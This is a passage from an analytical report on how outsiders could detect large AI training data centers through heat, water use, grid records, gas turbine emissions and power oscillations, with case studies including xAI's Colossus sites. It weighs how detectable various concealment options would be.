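The best case for thermal imaging comes from SatVu, a British satellite operator that sells it. In December 2025, the company published a 3.5-meter-resolution thermal image of a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas (SatVu, 2025). The company says the image distinguishes active from dormant parts of the site, including rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards. An analyst with an ordinary photograph can sometimes tell whether cooling equipment is running by looking for vapor or moving fans, but a transformer looks the same whether or not it is carrying power. Repeated thermal images could therefore help an analyst track a new campus as the owner switches it on section by section.

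SatVu didn't publish any temperatures or an estimate of the site's power. It also didn't compare the image with the operator's records, so outsiders can't tell how reliably warmth showed which units were running. SatVu described the activity in the image as "near-real-time" but didn't give the image's date. A Space.com article, *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, concludes that the image was most likely about two years old, because SatVu's only thermal satellite, HotSat-1, failed in December 2023. SatVu planned to launch a replacement in 2026.

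The article suggests that the site is Riot Platforms' bitcoin mine and puts its power use at 700 MW, which would be about three and a half to four times that of the reference facility. SatVu also knew where to point the camera. The image is therefore good evidence that 3.5-meter pixels are fine enough to study a very large, known site, but little evidence of whether they could help find an unknown one. Heat alone also wouldn't show whether a site mines bitcoin or trains AI, since both kinds of chips turn electricity into the same heat.

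Estimating megawatts from such an image would take more work. An analyst could start from the estimate based on counting fans and leave out the units that look cold. But a chiller fan one meter wide is much smaller than a 3.5-meter pixel. Operators can also run fans at partial speed, so a warm chiller could be working at 30 percent or full capacity.

### Warmer ground and warmer air

If data centers warmed the land around them for kilometers, even coarse free images might be enough to find them. Marinoni, Lio’ and colleagues (2026), in *The data heat island effect*, claim to have measured an effect of this size. They started from a list of more than 11,000 data centers and kept the 8,472 that lay outside dense cities. For each one, they compared monthly MODIS surface temperatures, on a 500-meter grid, after the data center opened with the average of the five years before. After removing seasonal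 effects, outliers and bad data, they found an average rise of 2.07 °C, with rises at individual sites between 0.3 and 9.1 °C. The average rise was still 1 °C at 4.5 km, and they detected some warming as far as 10 km away.

The study's serious flaw as evidence about waste heat is that it does not compare data centers with other new buildings. The blogger Andy Masley notes that roofs and roads can be 20 to 35 °C hotter than grass on a sunny day. At a difference of 20 °C, replacing grass with 25,000 square meters of roof and pavement would raise the average temperature of a 500-meter pixel by 2 °C, whatever was inside the building. The most extreme result, 9 °C, would require 112,500 square meters, which is less than many large data center campuses cover.

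Masley also checks whether waste heat could be the cause. He spreads all the heat from a 100 MW data center over a circle with a radius of 1.6 km, where the study found a rise of about 1.5 °C, and gets 12.5 watts per square meter. That would not be enough even if all the heat went into the ground. An outdoor surface loses at least 10 to 15 watts per square meter for every degree it warms, so keeping it 1.5 °C warmer would take at least 15 watts per square meter. Most of the heat rises or blows away, and if 2 to 5 percent reaches the ground, the warming is only 0.02 to 0.05 °C. The same calculation for the reference facility gives less than 0.1 °C.

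Judge (2026), in *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect*, reaches a similar conclusion and adds that most sites in the study were small, around 10 to 20 MW, and older than the AI boom. Judge isn't neutral, since he works for the Uptime Institute, which certifies and advises data centers, but Masley's calculation doesn't depend on Judge's claims. Judge does expect waste heat to matter more as sites grow and operators burn gas on site to generate power.

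The critics can't fully explain one result from Marinoni and colleagues. The temperature in their data jumps in the month when a data center opens, whereas construction should warm the site gradually. Masley admits that this puzzles him. The jump doesn't fit waste heat well either, since operators usually fill a new data center with servers over months or years. The opening dates in the database may actually be the dates when construction finished.

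The regional examples in the study are weaker still. Marinoni and colleagues mention an unusual rise of about 2 °C in Aragón, a Spanish region with many data centers, as support for their approach. Aragón covers about 48,000 square kilometers, so a gigawatt of data centers there would add 0.02 watts per square meter, far too little to warm the region measurably.

Ground measurements are more believable. David Sailor and two colleagues at Arizona State University mounted fast temperature sensors on cars and drove around four air-cooled data centers near Phoenix between June and October 2025. The sites ranged from a single 36 MW building to a 169 MW campus, nearly the size of the reference facility. They used several cars to measure the air upwind and downwind of a site at the same time. ASU News reports that the downwind air was 0.7 to 0.9 °C warmer on average, and at most 2.2 °C warmer. They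 could detect the difference up to about 500 meters from the edge of the site.

Comparing upwind and downwind air avoids much of the problem with the satellite study, because both measurements are from the same moment. Some of the problem remains, because the wind also picks up heat from the site's own roofs and parking lots. An inspector who can drive around a suspicious building could use the method to check whether it gives off a lot of heat. The method is of little use for searching a region, because the inspector has to come within a few hundred meters of the building. It would also work less well at a site with cooling towers, where much of the heat leaves in water vapor and warms the air less.

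### How much water evaporation takes

Evaporating a liter of water absorbs about 2.43 million joules. If the reference facility got rid of all its heat in this way, it would need:

189 MW × 86,400 seconds ≈ 16.3 trillion joules per day

16.3 trillion J ÷ 2.43 million J per liter ≈ 6.7 million liters per day

The full range of 174 to 204 MW gives 6.2 to 7.3 million liters. A real cooling tower evaporates somewhat less, because part of the heat warms the passing air. But evaporation leaves salts behind, and operators have to drain and replace some of the water before the salts build up. A site can therefore draw more water than it evaporates.

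Published estimates can be much higher. In *Data center cooling choices shift water impacts across the grid*, Alston, Love and Haider (2026) modeled a Michigan data center with 200 MW of IT power and water-cooled chillers. The modeled site consumes 6.45 million cubic meters of water a year, or 17.7 million liters a day. That is about 40 percent more than all the heat from its electricity use could evaporate, probably because they deliberately chose worst-case values from a US government report on data center energy use, which may include the drained water. For a modern AI site, the estimate is best read as an upper limit.

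A large data center's water use is less conspicuous than its electricity use. At 300 gallons a day per household, 6.7 million liters of water a day would supply about 5,900 American homes, while the reference facility uses as much power as 130,000 to 150,000 homes. A new water customer of this size would be hard to miss in a small town but might not stand out in farming country. According to Epoch AI, US data centers directly used about 17.4 billion gallons of water in 2023, and agriculture used about 2,000 times as much.

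Measurements in rivers and streams would not reveal a single site either. Alston and colleagues also modeled three proposed data centers in Michigan with a combined maximum demand of 4,625 MW. The share of available water that people consume rose by 6.74 percentage points over the year in the most affected river subbasin. The reference facility has about 4 percent of that power, so it would probably raise that share by a few tenths of a point at most, which natural rainfall variation would easily hide.

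### Vapor plumes and water records

When warm, damp air from a cooling tower meets cold air, some of its water vapor condenses into a white plume. An analyst can see the plume in a photograph, as Epoch AI's researchers apparently did at Huawei's Horinger campus. The plume is evidence that the tower is working, but its size is a poor guide to how much heat the site produces, because the same tower can produce a long plume on a damp winter morning and none on a dry summer afternoon. Factories and power plants also produce plumes. Some operators suppress the plume by mixing warm, dry air into the exhaust, which requires extra equipment and doesn't change the amount of heat.

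Water permits and utility records can reveal more than the plume does. In the United States, a site often needs a permit to pump water from a river or aquifer, and it needs a Clean Water Act permit to discharge water into a river. If the site buys its water from a utility, the utility has meter readings and bills. These records can contain an address, the planned volume of water and sometimes the type of cooling.

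The water flow listed in a permit is easy to mistake for water consumption. The permit for one building of Google's data center in Omaha, which Epoch AI used to check its cooling model, gives a flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, or about 790 million liters a day, circulating through the cooling towers. Removing the 211.7 MW of heat that these towers can handle would evaporate about 7.5 million liters a day, or one percent of that flow.

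Water meter readings have an advantage over satellite images because they track the site's operation. Evaporating a million liters of water a day removes about 28 MW of heat. From monthly readings, an investigator could see roughly when a data center started up and how its load grew. The load estimate would still be very uncertain unless the investigator knew how much water the operator drains and how much heat leaves as warm air.

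Outsiders can't always see the readings, because companies may claim that water use is a trade secret. In 2021 the city of The Dalles, Oregon, went to court to keep Google's water use from a newspaper, The Oregonian. The city dropped the case the next year and released figures showing that Google's data centers used more than a quarter of its water. Getting those figures took about a year, even though the data centers' locations were publicly known. A government that wanted to hide its own project could withhold the water records, as it could with electricity data.

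The cooling water used on site is only part of a data center's total water use. *The Hidden Water Geography of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) separates it from the water that power plants consume to supply data centers with electricity. The power plants' water use doesn't help locate a site, because the plants may be far away and serve many other customers.

### Cooling without evaporation

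An operator can avoid most water use by cooling with air, but company statements about "closed-loop" or "liquid" cooling don't show whether it has done so. Alston and colleagues point out that liquid cooling describes how heat leaves the servers, and that the heat may still leave the building through a cooling tower. The same coolant can circulate for years while water in a separate loop evaporates outside.

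In their model, replacing the 200 MW site's water-cooled chillers with air-cooled ones cuts its water use by 97 percent, from 6.45 to 0.21 million cubic meters a year, but raises its electricity use by 32 percent, from 3.08 to 4.06 terawatt-hours. Power plants consume more water to generate the extra electricity, but total water use still falls by 44 percent. The switch therefore makes the site harder to find in water records but easier to find in electricity records.

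A 32 percent increase is probably too high for a modern AI data center. The model's electricity figures imply a PUE of 1.76 with water cooling and 2.32 with air cooling, while Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4 for the sites it tracks. At a PUE of 1.2, the reference facility uses 29 MW of its 174 MW for everything besides computing. Increasing the total by 32 percent would add 56 MW, almost tripling that overhead.

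The extra fan area that dry cooling needs is easier to estimate. If air leaves a fan at 10 meters per second and is 8 to 14 °C warmer than when it entered, as in Phoenix, each square meter of fan opening removes about 0.09 to 0.17 MW. The cooling towers in Omaha remove about 0.6 MW per square meter. The reference facility would therefore need roughly 1,100 to 2,000 square meters of fan opening with dry cooling, compared with 300 for evaporative towers. That is about 1,400 to 2,600 fans one meter wide, all outdoors where an analyst can count them. If the openings take up a quarter of the ground or roof that the equipment occupies, the equipment covers about 0.5 to 0.8 hectares instead of 0.12.

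Alston and colleagues also modeled a hybrid site that cools with outside air in suitable weather and with water the rest of the time. It used about half as much water as the water-cooled site and the least electricity of the three designs. But they gave its air mode the most favorable efficiency figures and its water mode the least favorable, so some of the advantage comes from their assumptions. The hybrid could use outside air on only 25 percent of days, because it needed an average temperature of at most 27 °C and average humidity of at most 70 percent. In December, when Michigan is cold but damp, it could use outside air on 3 percent of days. An owner who chose this design to avoid attention would still have to buy large amounts of water for most of the year.

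### Sending the heat somewhere else

The remaining option is to send the heat to a user that can absorb it, such as a district heating system, which pipes hot water from a central source to homes and offices. AI servers suit this better than most servers because liquid cooling collects their heat in one place. *Recasting AI Data Centers as Engines for Carbon Removal* (2026), which proposes using the heat to capture carbon dioxide from the air, assumes that an operator can recover 89 percent of the waste heat from servers with eight AI chips, compared with 46 percent from servers without such chips. The reference facility's servers give off about 128 MW, so about 114 MW would be available at that rate. The site would still have to release the other 14 MW, and the heat from the rest of its equipment, some other way.

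The recovered heat is often too cool for a heating network, so the operator may need heat pumps to warm it. A heat pump that delivers four units of heat for each unit of electricity would use 38 MW to upgrade the 114 MW, and the network would have to take 152 MW. If a home needs 10,000 to 15,000 kilowatt-hours of heat a year, 152 MW would meet the average demand of about 90,000 to 130,000 homes. Demand drops in summer, when people need little more than hot water, so the site would still need enough ordinary cooling equipment for the warm months. The network company's records would show a supplier that provides as much heat as a power plant.

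A city's sewers carry too little water to hide the reference facility's heat. A city of one million people produces about 250,000 cubic meters of sewage a day, assuming 250 liters per person. If the facility released all its heat into that flow, the sewage would warm by nearly 16 °C, and operators at the treatment plant would almost certainly notice.

A river can absorb more heat. Once the water has mixed, 189 MW of waste heat warms a river flowing at 45 cubic meters per second by 1 °C, and one with a third of that flow by 3 °C. The water near the outlet would be warmer. As Epoch AI notes, hot water can harm aquatic wildlife, and the Clean Water Act regulates its release in the United States.

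Wasil and colleagues list pumping heat into a large body of water as a way to evade remote sensing. The size matters because warm water is easier to see from above than warm air. Warm water tends to float, and its surface emits infrared radiation that a satellite can measure. Landsat could miss a warm streak in a river narrower than its 100-meter pixels, since each pixel would average the water with the banks, but a sensor with 3.5-meter pixels could follow the streak back to the outlet. Hiding the heat from such a sensor would take a much larger river, a deep lake or the sea.

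## What do the grid connection and on-site power plants reveal?

All the heat the reference facility gives off comes from the electricity it uses. Most data centers of this size draw their power from the public grid, and connecting a load of 174 to 204 MW takes months or years of work by people outside the company. An owner who generates power on site can avoid most of that work, but the generators and their fuel leave other traces.

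### Connecting 200 MW

In the United States, the developer first tells the local utility where the site is, how much power it will need and when. At this stage the utility's planners know about the project, and often a few local officials who have signed confidentiality agreements do too. Other people may not recognize the name on the application. For example, xAI built its power plant in Mississippi through a subsidiary called MZX Tech.

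Engineers then simulate the grid with the new load to find which lines and transformers it would overload, including when another part of the grid fails. A load of 200 MW affects neighboring networks, so the utility must involve the owners of the transmission lines and, in much of the country, a regional grid operator. Some of these bodies decide in public. For example, the board of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal power company that supplies Memphis, must vote on loads above 100 MW. Grid operators more often publish totals without customers' names, but even these can help. Epoch AI lists among its sources a 2024 report by MISO, a grid operator in the central United States, on new loads, many of which were large data centers.

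Building the grid connection reveals the site to more people. A new transmission line usually needs approval from a state regulator, which publishes the route and holds hearings, and every landowner along the route gets a notice. A developer who builds beside an existing high-voltage line avoids most of this but still needs a substation. The reference facility might use three transformers of about 100 MW each, so that two can carry the site if one fails. Each weighs 100 tonnes or more. Factories make them to order, and in recent years buyers have often waited two to four years. The manufacturer, the hauler and the road authority all learn where each transformer is going.

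The process can go faster. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Memphis utility was still planning a larger substation for xAI's Colossus 1 in July 2024, and that substation was delivering 142 MW by May 2025.

Finally, the utility installs a meter that records the load every few minutes. American utilities generally keep individual customers' readings confidential, but the federal government publishes each utility's yearly sales. The reference facility would use 0.9 to 1.4 terawatt-hours a year at its likely average load of 105 to 163 MW. That increase would be noticeable in the sales of a small rural utility but not in those of a large one.

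| Step | Who learns of it | What usually becomes public in the United States | What usually becomes public in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Utility, some local officials | Little | Sometimes a local investment filing |
| System studies | Transmission owner, grid operator | Regional totals, some lists of new loads | Little |
| Line and substation | Regulators, landowners, builders | Route maps, hearings, building permits | Many environmental assessments |
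| Transformers | Manufacturer, haulers, road authorities | Little | Some tenders by grid companies |
| Metering | Utility | Yearly sales of the whole utility | Regional totals |

In China, state-owned companies run the grid, so a government project could go through every step without any private company outside the project learning its purpose. Chinese law also exempts secret projects from publishing their environmental assessments. The United Arab Emirates also discloses little. At the Ajman site, the federation's analyst found a state utility power station next door, in a plain white-roofed building that a stranger to the area could easily have mistaken for a warehouse.

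### Who else has a flat load

A large AI data center's meter readings stay nearly flat day and night, except that they rise on hot afternoons, when cooling takes more power, and drop when a training run stops. A training cluster's load can also fluctuate from second to second, but an ordinary billing meter doesn't show this because it records averages.

Several of the other customers with flat loads can be as large. An aluminum smelter needs about 14 megawatt-hours for each tonne of metal, so 189 MW, the midpoint for the reference facility, would supply an ordinary-sized smelter making about 118,000 tonnes a year. Chip factories run their clean rooms day and night, and the largest use well over 100 MW. Chemical plants that make chlorine by passing current through salt water also have flat loads. There are also many data centers to distinguish among. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate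 of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, which probably leaves out many company-owned and Chinese ones.

An investigator can rule out some of these by looking at what else enters and leaves the site. The smelter would take in nearly 240,000 tonnes of alumina a year, about 650 tonnes a day, and send out metal. A data center receives truckloads of servers for a few months and then very little. Cryptocurrency mines are much harder to exclude because they are also buildings full of chips. Many shut down for a few hours when electricity is expensive, which an AI company with billions of dollars of chips has less reason to do. But this is a difference in business habits. Some mining companies have also converted their sites to AI, which can leave the power connection and the size of the load unchanged.

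Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining power data with images, since a building that looks ordinary from above may still use an unusually large amount of electricity. A grid authority could list its largest electricity customers, use the images to remove those with visible smelting or chemical equipment, and inspect the rest. With a threshold of 200 MW, the remaining list should be short in most countries.

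### Replacing the meter with a power plant

Behind-the-meter power is electricity generated on or beside the site, so the public grid's meter doesn't record it. But at the scale of the reference facility, a power plant is at least as conspicuous as a grid connection. This counts against Koopmanschap and Barten's view that behind-the-meter power is a relatively easy way to defeat power monitoring at any scale.

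Take simple-cycle gas turbines, which are essentially jet engines that drive generators. If they turn 35 percent of the fuel's energy into electricity, the reference facility needs:

189 MW ÷ 0.35 = 540 MW of fuel

540 MW − 189 MW = 351 MW of heat in the exhaust

The chips also turn the 189 MW of electricity into heat, so on-site generation almost triples the heat that leaves the site. The turbine exhaust leaves the stacks at around 500 °C, while the air from the cooling fans is only slightly warmer than its surroundings. A thermal camera can therefore detect a running turbine far more easily than a running data hall.

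Fuel also has to reach the site. Burning 540 MW of natural gas takes about 1.2 million cubic meters a day, which requires a pipeline. Diesel generators with an efficiency of 40 percent would burn 1.1 million liters a day, or about 38 tanker trucks, throughout the training run. Diesel is practical during a power cut, but so many deliveries would make it a poor choice for keeping a facility secret.

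In the United States, gas turbines normally need an air permit, as backup generators do, and the applications are often just as detailed. Interstate pipeline companies also file their transportation contracts with federal regulators. These records may therefore be more useful to outsiders than grid records when a US site generates its own power from gas. On-site gas is becoming common enough that a turbine yard alone no longer attracts much suspicion. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 189 gigawatts of gas capacity to supply US data centers directly was in development by mid-2026.

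### The turbines in Memphis and Southaven

xAI's sites show how much of this outsiders can find out when the owner is in a hurry and regulators don't insist on permits. Colossus 1 in Memphis now takes about 300 MW from the TVA grid and the rest from about a dozen turbines, according to WPLN, a Nashville radio station. Sources disagree about the permits for the 35 turbines that stood there in the spring of 2025. The Federation of American Scientists says that permits were available for 15 of them, while Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*, an investigation by a nonprofit newsroom, reports that county officials said no permit was necessary and approved 15 turbines only in July. Thermal images published by an environmental law group in April showed more than 30 of the turbines running.

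For Colossus 2, xAI put its turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The state's regulator told the company in July 2025 that the turbines would not need permits because each one sat on a trailer and would stay for less than 12 months. Without a permit application, the public had no official description of the plant, and residents learned of it when black fences went up. In late January 2026, Floodlight flew a thermal drone over the site and counted 27 turbines, 15 of which were running. Floodlight also obtained state records showing that xAI had used 18 of the turbines since at least November.

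The drone showed which turbines were hot at that moment, which an ordinary photograph could not have done, but it did not measure their output. The NAACP, a civil rights group that sued xAI in April, put the capacity of the 27 turbines at 495 MW or more, an average of about 18 MW each. Fifteen turbines of average capacity would supply 275 MW at full power, but the actual output could have been lower, because a turbine at half power also has a hot stack.

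That count was soon out of date. In July, emails between the regulator and xAI's consultants showed 59 turbines for Colossus 2, about twice the number xAI had acknowledged in public. Reuters obtained the emails through a public records request and reported them in *Pollution from Musk’s unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities*. Two of the turbines were at another site, which the reporters could not locate. By August, a state order listed 69 turbines at Southaven with a capacity of 1,771 MW, more than nine times the power needs of the reference facility.

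A federal judge ruled on October 30 that the turbines do not count as mobile sources and let the lawsuit over the missing permits proceed (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). If that view prevails, putting turbines on trailers will no longer let companies avoid the permit paperwork that outside researchers rely on.

### Measuring the exhaust from orbit

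Nitrogen and oxygen from the air combine in a hot flame to form nitrogen oxides. Satellites can measure one of these, nitrogen dioxide, by the sunlight it absorbs. NASA's TEMPO instrument stays above one part of the Earth and scans North America every daylight hour, with pixels of 2 by 4.5 km. Two research groups used it to study Southaven.

Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, rotated each cloud-free scan so that the wind always blew in the same direction. They then averaged the scans over two-week periods, which reduced random noise and made the faint plume easier to detect. They subtracted the city's pollution from before the turbines arrived, measured the nitrogen dioxide in slices across the plume, and multiplied by the wind speed to get an hourly emission rate. When they tested the method on seven power plants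 with monitors in their stacks, it underestimated emissions by an average factor of 1.78, so they multiplied their Southaven estimates by 1.78.

The study first detected a plume in December 2025, when emissions were 530 ± 220 kg of nitrogen oxides per hour. After February 2026, they averaged 870 kg per hour. The study concludes that this was about 19 times the expected level, which it takes to be the 47 kg per hour under the permit Mississippi issued in March for 41 permanent turbines. The ratio is a little misleading because the permit covers turbines with a catalyst that removes most of the nitrogen oxides, while most of the turbines running were temporary ones without it.

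To test whether the increase was unusual, Qiang and colleagues compared the air within 5 km of the turbines with the air 10 to 20 km away, using the same days and hours in 2024 and 2025 as a baseline. From April to July 2026, nitrogen dioxide near the turbines rose by about 49 percent of its earlier average. A second satellite instrument, TROPOMI, also recorded a rise, the most anomalous among 656 urban locations in the country. Two nearby gas plants could not have caused the rise, since they would have had to emit about 75 times as much as they did.

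Their most important result for finding unknown sites comes from a wide-area search that did not start from a list of suspected sources. In August and September, Southaven ranked first among 227,072 grid cells across the contiguous United States. In the spring data, it ranked first or second in every version of the search, and only a Colorado wildfire ever ranked above it. The search worked, but the researchers already knew where the site was when they designed it.

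The two groups disagree about how much the turbines emit. Qiang and colleagues' inventory, based on the turbine models, their known emission rates and their running time, gives 216 kg per hour for April to July, a quarter of Gauld and colleagues' satellite estimate. The slight difference in periods doesn't explain the gap, and neither does the scaling factor, because the satellite estimate would still be 489 kg per hour without it. Gauld and colleagues' figure implies at least 0.93 kg per megawatt-hour for turbines without a catalyst. The inventory uses 0.46 kg on average, and stack tests of two similar turbines elsewhere found 0.36 and 0.38 kg. Either the Southaven turbines emit much more per megawatt-hour than the tested ones or the satellite method overestimates emissions in a city, and only monitors in the stacks could show which.

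Gas supply is a better guide to a data center's power than pollution, because nitrogen oxide emissions per megawatt-hour can vary tenfold with the equipment, while fuel use varies much less. Qiang and colleagues found that the site's contracted pipeline capacity increased on May 7, 2026, the same month the fleet reached 1.5 gigawatts. They also checked their inventory against scheduled gas deliveries, which gave a compatible result of 181 to 309 kg per hour from mid-July to September.

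Colossus 1 was the subject of an earlier dispute, in which both sides had weaker data. University of Memphis researchers, writing in The Conversation's *Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens*, modeled the turbines' emissions and calculated that fine particles would increase by about 1 percent. Satellite data showed no significant change in particles, and a two-day ground test in June 2025 was consistent with the model. But the emission figures came from the company, a caveat included in The Daily Memphian's headline, *Professor says xAI turbines don't affect air quality if company's claims are true*. Chow (2025), in *'We Are the Last of the Forgotten'* for TIME, reported a University of Tennessee analysis that found 3 percent more nitrogen dioxide on average after June 2024 and a 79 percent rise in peak levels around the site.

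These findings conflict less than the headlines suggest, because they concern different pollutants, and a peak can rise sharply while the average barely changes. Weather could also easily explain a 3 percent change. Someone who didn't already know where the data center was could not have found it from either study.

Supplying the reference facility's 189 MW with turbines like those at Southaven would release 87 kg of nitrogen oxides per hour at the inventory's rate, or 176 kg at the satellite rate. Both are far below the 530 kg per hour at which Gauld and colleagues first saw a plume. Qiang and colleagues found that each additional 100 MW of turbines without a catalyst raised nitrogen dioxide by about 7 percent of the earlier spring average. The reference facility would therefore add about 13 percent, which is less than the margin of error on their spring result, about 24 percentage points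 either way. With catalysts, the facility would emit about 8 kg per hour, and Gauld and colleagues say their method could not detect even 47 kg. Nitrogen dioxide can therefore reveal a gigawatt of turbines without pollution controls, but probably not a site the size of the reference facility, and certainly not one with ordinary controls.

### Reactors, solar panels and existing power stations

Scher and Thiergart suggest that reactors of the size used in naval vessels could power a covert site. A reactor would remove several of the traces described above, since it burns no gas, emits no nitrogen oxides and can run for years without new fuel. Russia's newest icebreaker reactors each produce 175 MW of heat, enough for about 55 MW of electricity in a land-based plant, so four could supply the reference facility.

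Naval reactors are hard to get. Only a handful of countries build them, in a few yards that foreign intelligence services watch closely. Submarine reactors also mainly drive a propeller, so the project would need new turbines and generators. Even Russia, which has long experience with ship reactors, took 13 years, from 2007 to 2020, to build its floating power station and bring it into commercial operation, at a reported cost of around $700 million. The station, *Akademik Lomonosov*, uses two reactors of a ship design to produce 70 MW, less than half of the reference facility's power.

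The heat would also increase. At the efficiency of the icebreaker design, generating 189 MW of electricity takes about 600 MW of heat from the reactors, all of which is eventually released outside, either from the power plant or from the chips. That would warm a river flowing at 143 cubic meters per second by 1 °C. The suggestion is therefore plausible for a state with a nuclear navy, a coastal site and a decade to prepare, and more plausible for 50 MW than for 200 MW.

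Solar power needs no fuel or exhaust stack, but it is the easiest source to see. In a sunny desert, panels produce about a quarter of their rated power on average, so the reference facility would need around 760 MW of them. At 2 to 3 hectares per megawatt, they would cover 15 to 23 square kilometers, or at least 150,000 pixels in a free Sentinel-2 image. The site would also need about 3,000 megawatt-hours of batteries, which would fill some 600 shipping containers, to get through 16 hours of darkness and weak sunlight. A cloudy week would require more. A solar farm alone wouldn't prove that a data center was nearby, since many supply the grid, so an analyst would look for one with a large battery yard and no power line leading away.

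A data hall powered directly by an existing power station would probably show the fewest outward signs. The station already has a fuel supply, cooling, guards and high-voltage equipment, and the hall could take electricity before it reached the grid. If a 600 MW station diverted 189 MW, its deliveries to the grid would fall by almost a third while its fuel use and emissions stayed the same. American power plants report hourly emissions and monthly generation, so outsiders could notice this mismatch. In a country that keeps these figures secret, only the grid company would notice. Satellite images could still show the new hall and its cooling equipment, but the hall would stand among other industrial buildings.

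The table compares these sources for the reference facility. The costs are rough estimates from typical prices.

| Power source | Cost | Time until it delivers power | Attainable power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Tens to hundreds of millions of dollars | About 1 to 5 years | Over 1,000 MW |
| Gas turbines | $200 to $400 million | Months if turbines are available | 1,771 MW at Southaven |
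| Solar panels and batteries | About $1.5 billion | 1 to 2 years | Depends on land |
| Reactors of naval size | $2 billion or more | Around 10 years | 35 to 55 MW per reactor |
| Existing power station | Tens of millions of dollars | Months to 2 years | Hundreds of MW or more |

The choice of power source would depend more on time than on money. At Epoch AI's rate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, the reference facility would cost about $5.5 billion, and even the reactors would add less than 40 percent. But chips lose much of their value within a few years, so an owner can't leave them in storage while a shipyard finishes a reactor. Gas turbines are quick only for a buyer who can rent or find them. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* mentions an Oak Ridge report that puts the wait for some large models at more than five years. A government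 that already controls a power station would avoid that wait.

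## What electrical, radio and sound signals does a running cluster give off?

The power draw of a large training cluster can rise and fall by tens of megawatts every few seconds, in swings that occur between a billing meter's readings. The cluster and its supply equipment also produce magnetic fields, radio noise, sound and vibration, which someone without access to the meter might detect from outside the fence.

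### Why power rises and falls during training

Training proceeds in short steps. In each step, every GPU (graphics processing unit, the type of chip that does most AI training) processes its own share of the data and then exchanges results with the others. No GPU can start the next step until the exchange is complete. A GPU runs close to its maximum rated power while computing and can drop close to idle while waiting. Thousands of GPUs compute and wait at the same time, so their power swings add up. Longer pauses can occur when the system saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model from which training can resume after a failure.

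Engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA measured this pattern during a large training job on racks of DGX H100 servers, the same type as in the reference facility (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025, *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*). Most of the variation was between 0.2 and 3 hertz (Hz), or from one cycle every five seconds to three cycles a second. Power use in some jobs dips only once every few tens of seconds. The engineers say consumption can swing by tens of megawatts within a single data center.

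A rough calculation for the reference facility gives a swing of similar size. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of the engineering literature, puts idle power at 20 to 25 percent of full power. The facility's GPUs draw 70 MW at full power, so if all of them went idle together, the load would fall by 52 to 56 MW, nearly 30 percent of the site's 189 MW. Real swings are usually smaller, because programmers try to keep GPUs computing while data is in transit.

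A GPU can change its power draw within microseconds, but the fastest changes never reach the grid because the server's power supply reacts more slowly. According to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026), a review of measured data center behavior, this slower response limits changes in a whole facility's load to a timescale of roughly 50 milliseconds.

Utilities care about the slower swings because, at certain frequencies, they can make long power lines or turbine shafts in power stations resonate. In January 2019, a faulty power station in Florida drove an oscillation of about 200 MW, which stopped only when operators took the unit out of service. Southern Company, a utility group in the southeastern United States, now limits how much a customer's load may oscillate. According to Cheerla, the limit is 10 MW at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 Hz and 2.5 MW between 5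 and 55 Hz. If the reference facility's load dropped by 55 MW for half of each cycle, its main oscillation would have an amplitude of about 35 MW. To enforce such a limit, a utility has to install instruments that can also reveal a training cluster.

### Swings on a transmission line

The best public evidence that these swings can be seen beyond the site's own meter comes from Dominion Energy, Virginia's main utility. In July 2025, after one power line went out of service, the flow on another began to swing by 10 to 15 MW and set off overload alarms. Operators suspected the grid was becoming unstable. Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior*, traced the swings to a data center rated at 100 MW.

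The researchers used phasor measurement units, sensors that take time-stamped readings of voltage and current dozens of times a second. The readings showed a strong oscillation at 0.4 Hz and weaker ones at multiples of that frequency. The researchers compared how strongly each line took part in the oscillation and checked whether changes in power were driving changes in voltage. This narrowed the source down to one of the data center's two supply connections. The swings were present before the outage, but operators noticed them only when the outage forced the site's power through a single line.

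The trace worked partly because Dominion already had a sensor at the data center's substation. Farther away, the swing split among several lines and transformers and became too weak to matter. The nearest power station on the 230 kV network, with four generators and a capacity of 700 MW, showed no relevant response. An observer would therefore need sensors within a few substations of the site.

Mishra and colleagues also examined about a year of readings and found that the pattern's frequency kept changing. It was 0.7 Hz in the summer of 2024 and most often 0.2 Hz after that. A 0.4 Hz pattern didn't appear until nearly a year after the site started up. Each pattern lasted at least several days. A utility therefore can't search its records for one fixed pattern.

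Existing sensors can measure these oscillations fairly well. *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues, 2026), a report from a US national laboratory, found that phasor measurement units work well for oscillations of about 0.1 to 2 Hz, which covers most of the range that Choukse and colleagues recorded. Filters inside the units weaken faster oscillations, so measuring those properly requires recordings of the full electrical waveform, which produce far more data. Dominion has over 1,000 phasor measurement units, according to slides by its software supplier, Electric Power Group (2025), but few utilities serve as many data centers.

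Splitting a cluster across several sites may not remove the signal, because a shared training run makes their loads move together. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) argues that grid control rooms miss this today because operators see a separate alarm panel for each substation. It proposes an index of how much of the variation in load at several substations a single pattern can explain. For three substations with unrelated loads of similar variability, the index would be about one third, rising to 1 if the loads moved in lockstep. A high index could also have other causes, such as a hot afternoon that raises several loads at once. Because the method starts from a list of substations that serve data centers, it would be more useful for linking suspected sites than for finding them.

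A foreign state would have to steal the utility's readings or, as Wasil and colleagues suggest, measure grid activity with its own devices. On a fairly strong grid, the reference facility's 55 MW swing might change the local voltage by 0.1 percent, which a good sensor in a nearby wall outlet could record. The sensor would have to distinguish the swing's regular pattern from the electrical noise of every other customer. That is plausible near a suspected site, but none of the published field studies discussed here has tried it.

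### Telling training from other work

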